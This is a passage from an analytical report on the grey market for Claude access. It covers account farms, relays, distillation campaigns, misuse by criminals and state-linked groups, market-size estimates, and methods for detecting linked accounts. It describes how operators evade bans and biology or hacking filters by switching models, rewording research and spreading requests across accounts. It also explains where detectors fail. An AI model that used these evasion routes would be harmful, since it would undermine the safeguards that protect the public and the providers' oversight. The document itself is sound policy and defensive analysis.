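It is also unclear how much the developers gained. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company couldn't quantify them precisely. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at programming, but this may be due to distillation or to their developers putting more effort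 into programming.

CNAS nevertheless considers the amount of data large enough to matter. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that, even divided among the three developers, this is far more than the estimated 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model.

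That comparison works for MiniMax and Moonshot but not for DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. The February campaign alone is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek depended on Claude. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July are much stronger evidence that Claude's output mattered to it.

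### Criminals

Many of the criminals in Anthropic's September report used API keys stolen from paying customers. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. People suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

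A stolen key gives a criminal free use of the model and makes the activity look like the victim's, so a verified name on the account would point investigators to the wrong person.

The clearest case of fraud through resold accounts involved a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio got access to Claude from Chinese resellers and used it to play over 4,700 fictional people, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, it sent about 2.36 million messages from these characters to at least 25,000 people.

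Buyers of cheap access can also become victims. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold "Claude" access that connected customers to a different model. Its software stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group then sold to other resellers.

### State-linked groups

Anthropic has reported that three Iranian accounts belonged to people working for or on behalf of state propaganda bodies. They registered using VPNs and foreign phone numbers and got past the phone check, but then repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and roles. Anthropic identified them from those details and public information.

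Its case studies of two espionage operations don't cover how the groups got their accounts. One was a Russian group that attacked Ukrainian and other European governments, and the other was a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations. Either group could have farmed accounts, bought them or signed up with false details, so these cases provide little evidence about the market.

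There is also limited evidence of military use. Anthropic believes that one user who reached Claude through Moonshot was probably affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army. The user uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Since the user thought the model was Moonshot's Kimi, the case doesn't show that the military was seeking access to Claude.

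In the summer of 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic AI systems, according to The Hacker News. The researchers may have used farmed accounts, but they could also have trained on public collections of Claude's answers.

### Users who return after a ban

Several banned operators came back quickly. Alibaba had one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that relied on disposable email addresses and virtual cards. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

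One platform for life scientists served dozens of researchers, including virologists at civilian and military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developers used resellers and fake accounts for their own work. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The researchers kept reaching Claude through partner companies whose service doesn't retain customers' requests.

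The evidence in other cases is less complete. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic also caught a relay being used to help with a grant application for poxvirus research. The relay shared internet addresses with an account farm that Anthropic had already banned. Anthropic found a political operation in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about a user who had returned to OpenAI's platform, but Anthropic didn't report how that user got back in.

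These cases show that determined operators can return, but not how often people do. Anthropic says it chose notable cases over typical ones. A report won't list users as returning actors if they gave up after a ban or returned unnoticed.

### Whether relays defeat misuse safeguards

Qian argues that relays weaken AI safety as well as regional restrictions, because they replace banned accounts and hide who is asking. A person could also split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and send them through different accounts. She suggests that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could use the same methods as a Chinese programmer.

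She overstates the relay's role when she writes that it, rather than the AI company, controls the computing behind a user's requests. A relay only forwards requests to the genuine model, which still runs on computers controlled by the AI company or its cloud partner. CNAS points out that relays therefore can't hide the prompts from the company. The company can still refuse a request, though it may not know who sent it.

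Refusals have worked in some cases where bans did not. On the life-science platform, Anthropic's biology filter blocked every request connected with a plan to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A researcher working on dangerous bird flu had to use older, weaker Claude models because the filters on the newer ones blocked such work. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable after the model's safeguards spoiled the results.

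But a refusal doesn't necessarily end the project. Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. The life-science platform began sending biology requests to more permissive models. Claude later helped edit the chikungunya research, which its authors now described as making the virus lose functions.

Filters are also less effective when each request looks harmless. No single conversation on the dating apps showed that the studio was deceiving its users, so Claude complied. Distillation is hard to detect for the same reason, since a request for a careful data analysis looks suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. These cases support Qian's point about spreading a task over many accounts, although neither involved a weapon.

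| Safeguard | Does it depend on identity? | Effect of a relay |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a dangerous request | No | Still works, if the request itself looks dangerous |
| Hiding the model's detailed reasoning | No | Still works, though some developers have found ways around it |
| Finding patterns across accounts | Partly: the company must link accounts but needn't know names | Harder, because the relay mixes customers |
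| Usage limits | Partly: they apply to each account | Weaker, because the relay can add accounts |
| Bans and regional restrictions | Yes | Much weaker |
| Vetted access to sensitive models | Yes | Weaker if a vetted customer shares access |

Identity matters most when a legitimate scientist and a dangerous one could make the same request. In two cases involving toxins, Anthropic's filter let most of the work through by design, because the research could lead to medicines as well as weapons. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities was through programmes for trusted users. A relay with access to such a programme would be a much more serious problem than one selling help with ordinary coding.

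So far, restricted access seems to have held up better than ordinary accounts. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the public. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and all of them failed, though it had stolen working keys for ordinary models from an AI vendor.

Checks and bans can be worthwhile even if they only raise costs. Klein told CNBC that stopping the abuse completely is very hard but that slowing it is worth the effort. The effect depends on the buyer. If every account in Alibaba's banned pool had needed a stand-in at the cheapest advertised price of about $10, replacing them all would have cost around $50,000. Alibaba could easily afford that, but it could ruin a small relay. One large relay already lists bans as a normal operating expense, according to CNAS, so its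 customers presumably pay higher prices. Some of those customers may give up, but nobody has measured how many, or whether they include the people AI companies most want to stop.

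## How large the market is

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people use farmed accounts or how much they spend. The most useful number comes from Anthropic, which estimates that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. That sum includes many customers who never bought a resold or farmed account, and leaves out much of the usage that relays sell at the deepest discounts. Other estimates count website visits, resellers or research projects, and each covers only part of the market.

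### What there is to count

One could measure the market by codes sold, accounts created, accounts banned, buyers, requests or money, but these measures don't convert neatly into one another. An account farm may need several codes to get one working account, or verify three accounts with one number. A relay may serve 20 customers from one account, or spread one customer's requests over ten accounts.

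Even money gives several answers. The table uses the illustrative prices from the earlier examples.

| Case | Customers pay the relay | Anthropic keeps | Official price of the usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 subscription, divided and fully used | $280 | $200 | $2,000 |
| $100 of Anthropic's free credit, resold at 10% | $10 | Nothing | $100 |
| $100 of usage on a stolen card, resold at 10% | $10 | Nothing, once the cardholder disputes the charge | $100 |
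| $100 of usage by a firm in an unsupported country, on its own account | Nothing | $100 | $100 |

The divided subscription could count as a trade of $200 or $2,000. Anthropic's estimate would include the firm in the last row even though it used no relay.

Nobody has data on the whole chain. A code seller knows how many codes it has sold but not how many of the resulting accounts are still open. A relay operator knows its own customers but not its competitors'. An AI company knows how many accounts it has, but not which of them are farmed or how many people use each one. The Cambridge index records the price and stock of codes, but not their sales. Revenue is the only measure for which a company has published both a total and an estimated share.

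### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) converted that share into dollars. According to its headline, buyers of grey-market access to Claude brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion. The calculation can be reproduced from the $33.242 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the nine months. Five percent of that is $1.66 billion and 7% is $2.33 billion.

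The arithmetic is correct, but the filing does not fully support the headline. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), the filing does not identify the customers. The estimate covers violations of Anthropic's usage policies as well as its commercial terms, so it would include a scammer who signed up honestly. It covers only customers whose violations Anthropic found.

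Revenue from the grey market can therefore be written as

R × v × g ÷ d,

where R is total revenue, v is the share that came from customers Anthropic flagged, g is the part of that share that came from grey-market access, and d is the fraction of grey-market revenue that Anthropic managed to find. Vedomosti's headline works only if g and d are both 1, or if the two errors happen to cancel out.

| Assumption | Grey-market revenue, nine months |
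|---|---|
| All flagged revenue was grey-market, and Anthropic found all of it | $1.66–2.33 billion |
| Half of the flagged revenue was grey-market | $0.83–1.16 billion |
| Anthropic found only half of the grey-market revenue | $3.32–4.65 billion |

The least certain assumption is g, which can only lower the estimate, while the assumption about detection can only raise it. Together, they give a range of $0.8 billion to almost $4.7 billion, and nothing in the filing rules out values beyond that range.

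Anthropic may miss some violators who buy through Amazon and Google. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through these two companies, which collect the customers' payments. As an extreme case, suppose that Anthropic could find violators only among its direct customers, that the same split held in 2026, and that violators were equally common in both groups. Violators' true share would then be 9% to 13% of revenue, or $3.1 billion to $4.4 billion. Anthropic probably catches some violators who come through the cloud companies, so the real figure should be lower.

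### Where the flagged money probably came from

Mint expects the 5% to 7% to include AI labs that train their models on Claude's answers. It probably does, but the known distillation campaigns can account for only a small part of the revenue. Anthropic's September report gave volumes for five developers, which together generated about 190 million exchanges. Nathan Lambert's highest estimate for the February campaigns works out to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, the 190 million exchanges would total about 4.7 trillion tokens. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, they would have cost $119 million, or 7% of the lower revenue estimate. The labs may have spent more on ordinary programming, or on campaigns that Anthropic hasn't found.

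Cheap relays probably don't account for most of the estimated $1.66 billion either. If they charged 14 cents for each dollar of usage and passed everything they earned on to Anthropic, $1.66 billion would have paid for about $11.9 billion of usage at official prices, equal to more than a third of Anthropic's total revenue. A relay could only buy usage that cheaply by dividing subscriptions or finding some other large discount. Reuters puts subscriptions at $789 million of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, or about 17%. If that proportion held in 2026, divided subscriptions would have to make up 29% to 41% of all subscription revenue to explain the whole estimate.

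Much of the flagged money therefore probably came from customers who paid close to the official price, such as firms in unsupported countries. This inference rests on last year's mix of sales, which may have changed as revenue grew. If it's right, Anthropic's estimate and the discount relay trade overlap less than the Vedomosti headline suggests. A relay that runs on free credit or stolen cards could have thousands of customers but add little to Anthropic's revenue.

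An earlier figure also suggests firms with ties to unsupported countries were significant customers. When Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control in September 2025, one of its executives told the Financial Times the move would affect revenue by "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. If that means $100 million to $300 million a year, it would have been 2% to 7% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The similarity to the later 5% to 7% may be a coincidence, because many of these firms were allowed to use Claude until the rule changed. Some presumably stopped using it then, and others may have turned to relays or shell companies, but no published figure shows how many did.

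The average also doesn't show how quickly the sums grew. EconoTimes gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.956 billion, just over half of the nine-month total. If the flagged share was the same in every quarter, these customers were paying Anthropic about $280 million to $400 million a month by the summer.

Anthropic expects the share to shrink after it tightened enforcement in August and September, but warns that the estimate may change as it uncovers activity it had missed, and that some users may return through replacement accounts. A higher figure in a later filing could mean only that Anthropic has become better at finding violators.

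### Visits to relay websites

Lenhard's figure relates more directly to the relay trade. In *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, he reports that the ten busiest relays he tracks receive a combined 3.6 million visits a month. Willison pointed out that Lenhard relied mainly on one forum thread, but that criticism applies less to the traffic figure, which seems to come from Lenhard's own tracking. Still, outsiders usually have to estimate a website's traffic because only its owner has the server logs.

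Visits are a poor measure of customer numbers. If the average visitor came four times a month, 3.6 million visits would mean 900,000 visitors, but at 20 times a month it would mean 180,000. Some people use several relays and would be counted more than once. Others compare prices or browse without ever buying.

The figure could also be too low. A programmer needs the website to open an account and add money, but their software then sends requests straight to the relay's server, so a heavy user might visit the site once a month. The figure also leaves out relays below the top ten and resellers who work through shopping sites and chat groups.

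A reasonable guess is that the largest relays have a few hundred thousand customers in total. If so, a typical relay in the top ten would be much larger than the one Okta found, which had 881 users. If the ten had 180,000 visitors in total, they would average 18,000 each. Not all of these people would be using Claude or ChatGPT, since relays also sell access to Chinese models.

### Resellers in China

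DT Next, citing the South Korean newspaper The Chosun, reports that as many as six of the 30 companies in an office building in Beijing's Haidian district resell access to AI, and that there are reportedly tens of thousands of such businesses nationwide. The Chosun drew at least partly on The Information, a US technology news outlet. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) also reports about six such tenants in a Haidian building and links to The Information. These articles probably repeat one observation, so their agreement adds little evidence.

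Details can also change as a story is retold. DT Next dates Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese developers to March 2026, but Anthropic made them in February. Although harmless, the mistake is a reason to be careful with a number that has passed through three publications.

The building is good evidence that some resellers operate from ordinary offices, but it can't support a national estimate. If one in five firms there sells AI access, the proportion in a typical Chinese office building is surely much lower, because the building is in Haidian, the centre of Beijing's technology industry, and a reporter had good reason to pick a place where resellers were easy to find.

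The national figure is harder to assess because a "reseller" might be a relay with its own pool of accounts or a student who buys wholesale access and sells it to classmates. Estimating the number of buyers from the number of resellers therefore requires knowing how many customers a typical reseller has. If there were 20,000 resellers with ten customers each, they would have 200,000 customers. If each had as many as Okta's relay, they would have 17.6 million.

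Some estimates are much higher. The blogger gogoduck912 estimates that there were more than 1,000 relay sites in December 2023. By the end of 2024, the blogger writes, reports in Chinese-language communities put the number in the tens of thousands, and one frequently cited estimate was above 150,000. The blogger concedes that "no audited census exists". Demand rose in 2024, when OpenAI blocked access from China and new models attracted more users, but the number of real businesses probably did not grow 150-fold in a year.

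The estimates may differ because the higher ones count copies of the free relay software, which some people install only to manage their own API keys. A small reseller may also run several sites, or abandon one and leave it online.

Revenue gives a rough check on the count of 150,000 relays. If they had supplied all the flagged revenue in Vedomosti's upper figure, they would have paid Anthropic an average of about $1,700 a month each, the price of eight or nine $200 subscriptions. A part-time business could spend that much, but much of the flagged revenue probably came from elsewhere. The average would then be far lower, and most of the 150,000 could hardly be active sellers of Claude.

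### Singapore's use of Claude

Singapore ranked first in Claude use per person in April 2026, which Qian presents as a sign of how many people use Claude from China. She uses it in mainland China herself, and credits her VPN's Singapore connection with letting her do so without an identity check.

This kind of distortion especially affects small countries. Singapore has about 6 million residents, so 300,000 people connecting from China would add five apparent users for every 100 residents, which could put Singapore at the top of the table. Those 300,000 people would be about 0.02% of China's population.

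Singapore might rank near the top anyway because of its own technology industry, so the ranking doesn't show that this happened. It also doesn't show how far Singapore leads, and only the gap between Singapore's apparent and real use would be evidence about China.

The figure could overstate or understate Chinese demand. Treating all of Singapore's unusually high use as Chinese would exaggerate the demand. But people in China can also connect through Japan or the United States, where they would not stand out among the much larger numbers of local users.

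### Relays in research code

The best measurement of how common relays are comes from *Real Money, Fake Models*, which examined the 2,113 papers with published code accepted in 2024 at two major academic conferences, ICLR and ACL. It found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, and 21 of them (23%) used at least one relay.

The researchers then searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for other projects that used the same relay addresses. Some of those projects contained addresses of further relays, so they searched for those too, until they found no more. This is how they found the 17 relays and 187 papers that their audits drew on. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers, and most of the authors worked in places where access is restricted, such as China.

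The 23% figure is unusual in having a clear denominator, 92 projects. If these were a random sample of similar projects, the margin of error would run from about 15% to 32%. The count among these projects is more likely to be too low than too high, because the study would miss any relay whose address researchers had removed before publishing their code or kept in a private settings file.

The result doesn't carry over to AI users in general, because academics at these conferences are much more likely than the average customer to work in China and often have small budgets. The share also depends on the denominator, since the same 21 papers are only 1% of all those with published code. Each project counts once, whether it sent a hundred requests through a relay or a million.

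The count may also be out of date, because most of the papers date from 2023 and early 2024, before Anthropic introduced its document check and before programming agents became a major reason to buy access to Claude. Relays may be more common in research now, but nobody seems to have repeated the count.

The study also reports that the most widely used relay is associated with more than 5,900 citations and 58,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Zhang and colleagues use these numbers to show how far results obtained through relays may have spread. The numbers measure the popularity of the research rather than the relay, since a famous paper may have used the relay for one small experiment.

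### Accounts created and banned

The counts of fraudulent accounts come mainly from individual cases, such as the 24,000 in Anthropic's February report and the almost 25,000 in its June letter about Alibaba. The White House memo's figure of "tens of thousands" may be based on what Anthropic and other companies told officials, so it may not be independent confirmation.

These numbers are probably well below the total, because Anthropic publishes only selected cases and can't count accounts it hasn't detected. They may still overstate distillation, since some of the accounts also served other customers.

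Ban counts are no easier to interpret. Anthropic has reported banning nearly 5,000 accounts in one of Alibaba's pools, but there seems to be no comparable figure for OpenAI. A company's overall number of bans wouldn't help much, because it would mix account farms with spammers, suspected minors and people who broke other rules. It would also depend heavily on how fast the company acts. If farms replace each account as soon as they lose it, the number in use at any moment is

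bans per day × average days an account lasts.

Suppose a company banned one million farmed accounts in six months, or about 5,500 a day. If each account lasted a week, about 38,000 would be in use at once. If each lasted 30 days, about 165,000 would be. If the company then banned each account in half the time and the number in use stayed the same, its bans would double, so bans can rise even when the market isn't growing.

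Stripe measures sign-ups instead, so the share of customers who are fraudsters could be much smaller than its figure of one in six. If five people made 100 of 600 sign-ups and everyone else signed up once, the five would account for a sixth of the sign-ups but only about 1% of the people. Stripe also says that the abuse more than doubled in six months, according to AllMind's *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc*. The upward trend is more credible than the exact share.

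### Which estimates deserve the most weight

Direct measurements with a published method are the strongest evidence, although they cover narrow groups. Company disclosures come next, because companies have the best data, but outsiders can't check the figures and the companies have an interest in the result. Journalism ranks lower here because most of the articles repeat numbers without explaining where they came from. Sellers' claims are the weakest, since a shop can list stock it doesn't have or inflate its number of orders.

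Anthropic's disclosures are not equally reliable. The revenue estimate comes from a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where a seriously misleading statement could expose the company to lawsuits. Anthropic states on the cover that the prospectus is incomplete and may change, but an amended version in November kept the estimate of 5% to 7%. Anthropic also has little reason to exaggerate this figure, since it would prefer investors not to think that much of its revenue is at risk. It does have a reason to exaggerate in its reports on distillation, because they support its case for tighter controls on China.

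The table lists the main estimates from strongest to weakest. Lenhard's figure falls between the categories because it seems to be a measurement, but one that outsiders can't easily repeat.

| Estimate | Kind of evidence | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| 23% of API-using research projects used a relay (*Real Money, Fake Models*) | Direct measurement | Too low for those projects, too high for users in general |
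| 5–7% of revenue came from rule-breakers (Anthropic) | Company disclosure in a legal filing | Too low for all violations, probably too high for resold access |
| About 24,000 accounts in three campaigns (Anthropic) | Company disclosure | Too low for the market, possibly too high for the campaigns |
| 3.6 million monthly visits to ten relays (Lenhard) | Traffic tracking | Too high as a count of customers at those relays, but omits smaller ones |
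| Singapore leads in use per person (Qian) | Usage ranking, reported second-hand | Unclear |
| Six of 30 firms in one building (DT Next) | Journalism, third-hand | Much too high for other buildings |
| Tens of thousands of resellers (DT Next) | Journalism, third-hand | Unclear without a definition |
| More than 150,000 relays (gogoduck912) | Community estimate on a personal blog | Probably too high for active businesses |

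### What is known, and what would settle the rest

This can safely be called an established commercial market. Single networks have run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, relays have supplied researchers at leading conferences for years, and customers who broke Anthropic's rules paid the company more than a billion dollars in nine months. Companies suspected of distillation are almost certainly a small minority of the buyers, even if they send many requests.

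Several hundred thousand people plausibly buy access through relays, and thousands of businesses and individuals plausibly sell it. There could also be millions of buyers. The evidence doesn't support an estimate of how much customers pay relays, because the only large sum on record is what Anthropic received, and Anthropic receives nothing for some of the cheapest access.

Anthropic could narrow the range most easily by dividing its 5% to 7% into resale, use from unsupported countries, distillation and other violations. It could also estimate what it misses by thoroughly investigating 1,000 accounts drawn at random, with each account's chance of selection proportional to its spending. This would give an estimate of violators' share of revenue that doesn't depend on which accounts had already looked suspicious. If 60 of the 1,000 turned out to be violators, the true share would probably be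 between 4.5% and 7.5%. Some violators would pass even a thorough investigation, but fewer than pass the automatic checks.

Holidays could help show how much of the Claude use that appears to come from Singapore actually comes from China. Mainland China has a week off at the start of October, and Singapore doesn't. If apparent Singapore use fell by 20% that week, and use by customers known to be in China fell by 50%, about 40% of Singapore's apparent use would be Chinese. Anthropic has the daily data to make this estimate.

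Researchers could estimate the number of relays without help from any company by comparing two independently compiled lists. If one list had 100 relays, the other had 200, and 20 appeared on both, the first list would contain a tenth of the relays on the second. That suggests it contains about a tenth of all relays, for a total of about 1,000. Popular relays are more likely to appear on both lists, so the method would tend to underestimate the total. Estimating the number of customers would also require user counts from a range of relays, like the one Okta obtained through a reseller's configuration error.

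## Finding linked accounts after sign-up

AI companies keep watching accounts after sign-up, because a rented phone number or a paid stand-in can get almost anyone through the earlier checks. They look for linked accounts, which seem separate but have a single operator. Any one of these may look like a busy programmer's account, so a company has to compare accounts to notice, for example, that a hundred of them share a payment card or send nearly the same requests.

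### What companies compare

Companies give few details of their methods, probably because details would help the people they are trying to catch. The kinds of signal they have disclosed are fairly ordinary, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What may link the accounts | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | One card pays for several accounts | A parent or small firm pays for everyone |
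| Timing | Accounts open together or send requests in a coordinated rhythm | A class signs up on the same day |
| Network | Accounts use the same internet address | A university, office or VPN |
| Device | One computer signs in to several accounts | A family shares the computer |
| Prompts | Accounts send nearly identical requests | They use the same app or template |

Anthropic found several of these signals together in the DeepSeek case. The accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns, with timing so well coordinated that Anthropic suspected "load balancing", in which software spreads work across accounts. According to Adevărul, Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CNBC that two cruder signs are an account sending thousands of requests instead of a few dozen and many new accounts appearing at once.

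### How accounts are grouped

A common way to group accounts is to treat each one as a point and draw a line between any two that share something. Rare similarities, such as a shared payment card, count for more than common ones, such as a university network that thousands of strangers may use. Investigators then look for clusters of accounts with many strong connections.

Research on social networks and review sites has moved toward looking for links between accounts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that platforms used to judge posts one at a time, but that finding coordinated accounts requires studying the connections between them. For example, a system can look for fake reviewers who post at the same times and write alike. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026)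 proposes measuring whether the overall outcome looks distorted before checking which accounts took part. That order should make it harder to mistake harmless similarities between suspected accounts for evidence of guilt.

Accounts on AI services rarely interact publicly with one another, so AI companies have fewer connections to study. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested how much the timing of requests alone can reveal. An operator with many accounts needs software to decide which account sends the next request. If eight programs share 40 accounts and each waits for an answer before sending another request, at most eight requests are in progress at once. The number in progress also varies less than it would with 40 unrelated users.

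Khilar measures this with the ratio

R = Var(X₁ + … + X_M) ÷ [Var(X₁) + … + Var(X_M)],

where M is the number of accounts, Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress, and Var is the variance over time. Unrelated accounts give a ratio of about 1. Accounts that take turns give a lower one, because one becomes busy as another falls idle. The company needs only the start and finish times of requests, so it doesn't have to read them.

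The method works best when the company has already identified some of the accounts. In Khilar's earlier tests, an alarm based on what accounts asked found only 12–31% of the accounts in a campaign. Timing can help find the rest. Khilar added simulated campaigns to three one-hour records of real traffic from Chutes, a public AI platform. Each record had 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. The program started with a fifth of a campaign's accounts and ranked all the others by how likely they were to belong to it. With 20 minutes of data, it ranked a random member above a random outsider 94–100% of the time for four types of campaign.

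Even a good ranking can include many honest users near the top. When Khilar selected as many top-ranked accounts as the campaign contained, between 29% and 100% of them belonged to the campaign, depending on how the software spread its requests. Khilar simulated these campaigns, so real ones might be harder to find.

Searching without any known accounts was much less successful. In all three records, the program missed the simulated group it was meant to find. It did find a real group of 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. If software had assigned the requests at random, the gap between the busiest and quietest accounts would typically have been about 60 requests instead of eight. The accounts almost certainly shared software, but Khilar couldn't tell who ran them or whether they were doing anything wrong. A legitimate company that spreads its work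 over several accounts can produce the same pattern.

### Why most flags can be wrong

If farmed accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than farmed ones. Suppose a company has 100 million accounts, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, are farmed. A detector that catches 90% of the farmed accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones would produce 90,000 correct flags and 499,500 wrong ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

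In general, the share of correct flags is

pt ÷ [pt + (1 − p)f],

where p is the share of accounts that are farmed, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags. The table shows what happens if the company requires several shared signals before it flags an account.

| Detector | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
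| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 90,000 | 499,500 | 15% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 90,000 | 9,990 | 90% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 60,000 | 9,990 | 86% |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because a stricter rule usually misses more farmed accounts. The stricter rule still seems worthwhile, since the company would catch 30,000 fewer farmed accounts but wrongly flag almost 490,000 fewer honest users.

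Extra signals help less when they have the same innocent cause. If two unrelated signals each wrongly flag 0.5% of honest users, both will flag only 0.0025%. But a family that shares a computer probably shares a network and a payment card too. If a fifth of the honest users flagged by one signal were also flagged by the other, the combined rate would be 0.1%, or 99,900 wrong flags, which is more than the number of correct ones.

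Searching a group in which farmed accounts are more common also helps. If one account in six were farmed, the first detector in the table would be right about 97% of the time. This supports Khilar's recommendation to start with accounts a company has already caught and look for others connected to them. Without that starting point, if honest groups with shared software outnumbered campaigns ten to one, only about 9% of the groups found would be campaigns.

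Anthropic has reported a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its defences against distillation. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, this rate is for a classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, so it is weak evidence of how often Anthropic wrongly links accounts.

### Lawful users who lose their accounts

The best public data on mistaken bans come from Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier editions give the figures for the two previous half-years (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2026).

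| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to reverse a ban. The figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many people lost their accounts because of a supposed link to someone else.

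The 42,000 overturned bans probably understate the number of mistakes, because some honest users don't appeal and others may lose. But the number of people wrongly banned is probably far below 1.2 million, or 11% of all the bans, since an account farm has little reason to appeal over an account it can cheaply replace.

*Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes similar complaints from OpenAI's users in November. One user said OpenAI had banned him over a supposed link to an account it had already closed, then rejected his appeal in about an hour. Another, who said he had paid for ChatGPT for about four years, reported that OpenAI rejected one appeal within minutes and a second in about a minute. OpenAI hasn't said how many people were affected, and some of the bans may have been justified.

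An honest user who is banned can lose years of saved conversations, whereas an account farm may lose only a few dollars. Anthropic reduces this harm by letting users sign in to export their data after it bans their consumer accounts for breaking its usage policy. Companies could also restrict an account while a person reviews the evidence, especially if the only evidence is a link to another account. The delay would give account farms more time, so an immediate ban makes more sense when several independent signals agree.

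### Sharing indicators between companies

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to share information about distillation. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what members may share, including possible threat actors, methods of attack and technical indicators.

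The legal limits depend partly on what a company shares and with whom. The Stored Communications Act, which CNAS considers an obstacle, protects the content of communications more strictly than other customer records. Where the Act applies, a provider can generally give another private company a record such as an internet address, but it needs an exception to share the text of a customer's requests. The rules are stricter for giving customer records to the government than to another company.

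Companies also have to avoid weakening competition when they share information, for example by discussing prices or agreeing on which customers to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the Forum's legal and technical arrangements protect confidential information and ensure that members comply with antitrust law. These arrangements give members a safer way to share information, but Just Security found that uncertainty about antitrust law still discourages sharing.

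Sharing flags can also spread mistakes. If a company sent others a list of everyone flagged by the first detector in the example, about 85% of the people on it would be honest. Companies that receive such a list should therefore use it as a lead and look for their own evidence before banning anyone.

### Limiting what a new account is worth

Companies can also limit how much an account farm gains from each account. This is useful when detection is slow, and it does less harm to honest users than a mistaken ban.

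Suppose a relay needs $10,000 of usage a month and pays $10 to get each account through an identity check. If the company caps each account at $500 of usage a month, the relay needs 20 accounts and pays $200 for the checks. If the company lowers the cap to $50, the relay needs 200 accounts and pays $2,000, ten times as much.

Anthropic introduced weekly limits on paid Claude plans in August 2025, partly to discourage account sharing and resale. The Hans India's *Anthropic Sets Weekly Limits on Claude AI to Curb Misuse, Maintain Reliability* reports that the company expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of users. Limits like these should hurt relays that split subscriptions among users, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published figures on how they affected resale.

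| Measure | Cost to an operator with many accounts | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Spending or usage cap | Per account, since the same usage requires more accounts | Small, except for heavy users |
| Delayed credit | Per account, since each must survive the wait | A slower start |
| Gradual access | Per account, since each needs its own record of good use | A slower start, especially for a new business |
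| Hardware key | Mostly per operator, since one key can protect several accounts | The price of a key and the risk of losing it |

An operator can spread the cost of a hardware key over many accounts, as with a shared phone number. A $50 key used for 100 accounts adds only 50 cents to the cost of each. A company could prevent this by requiring a separate key for each account, but the burden on honest users would remain.

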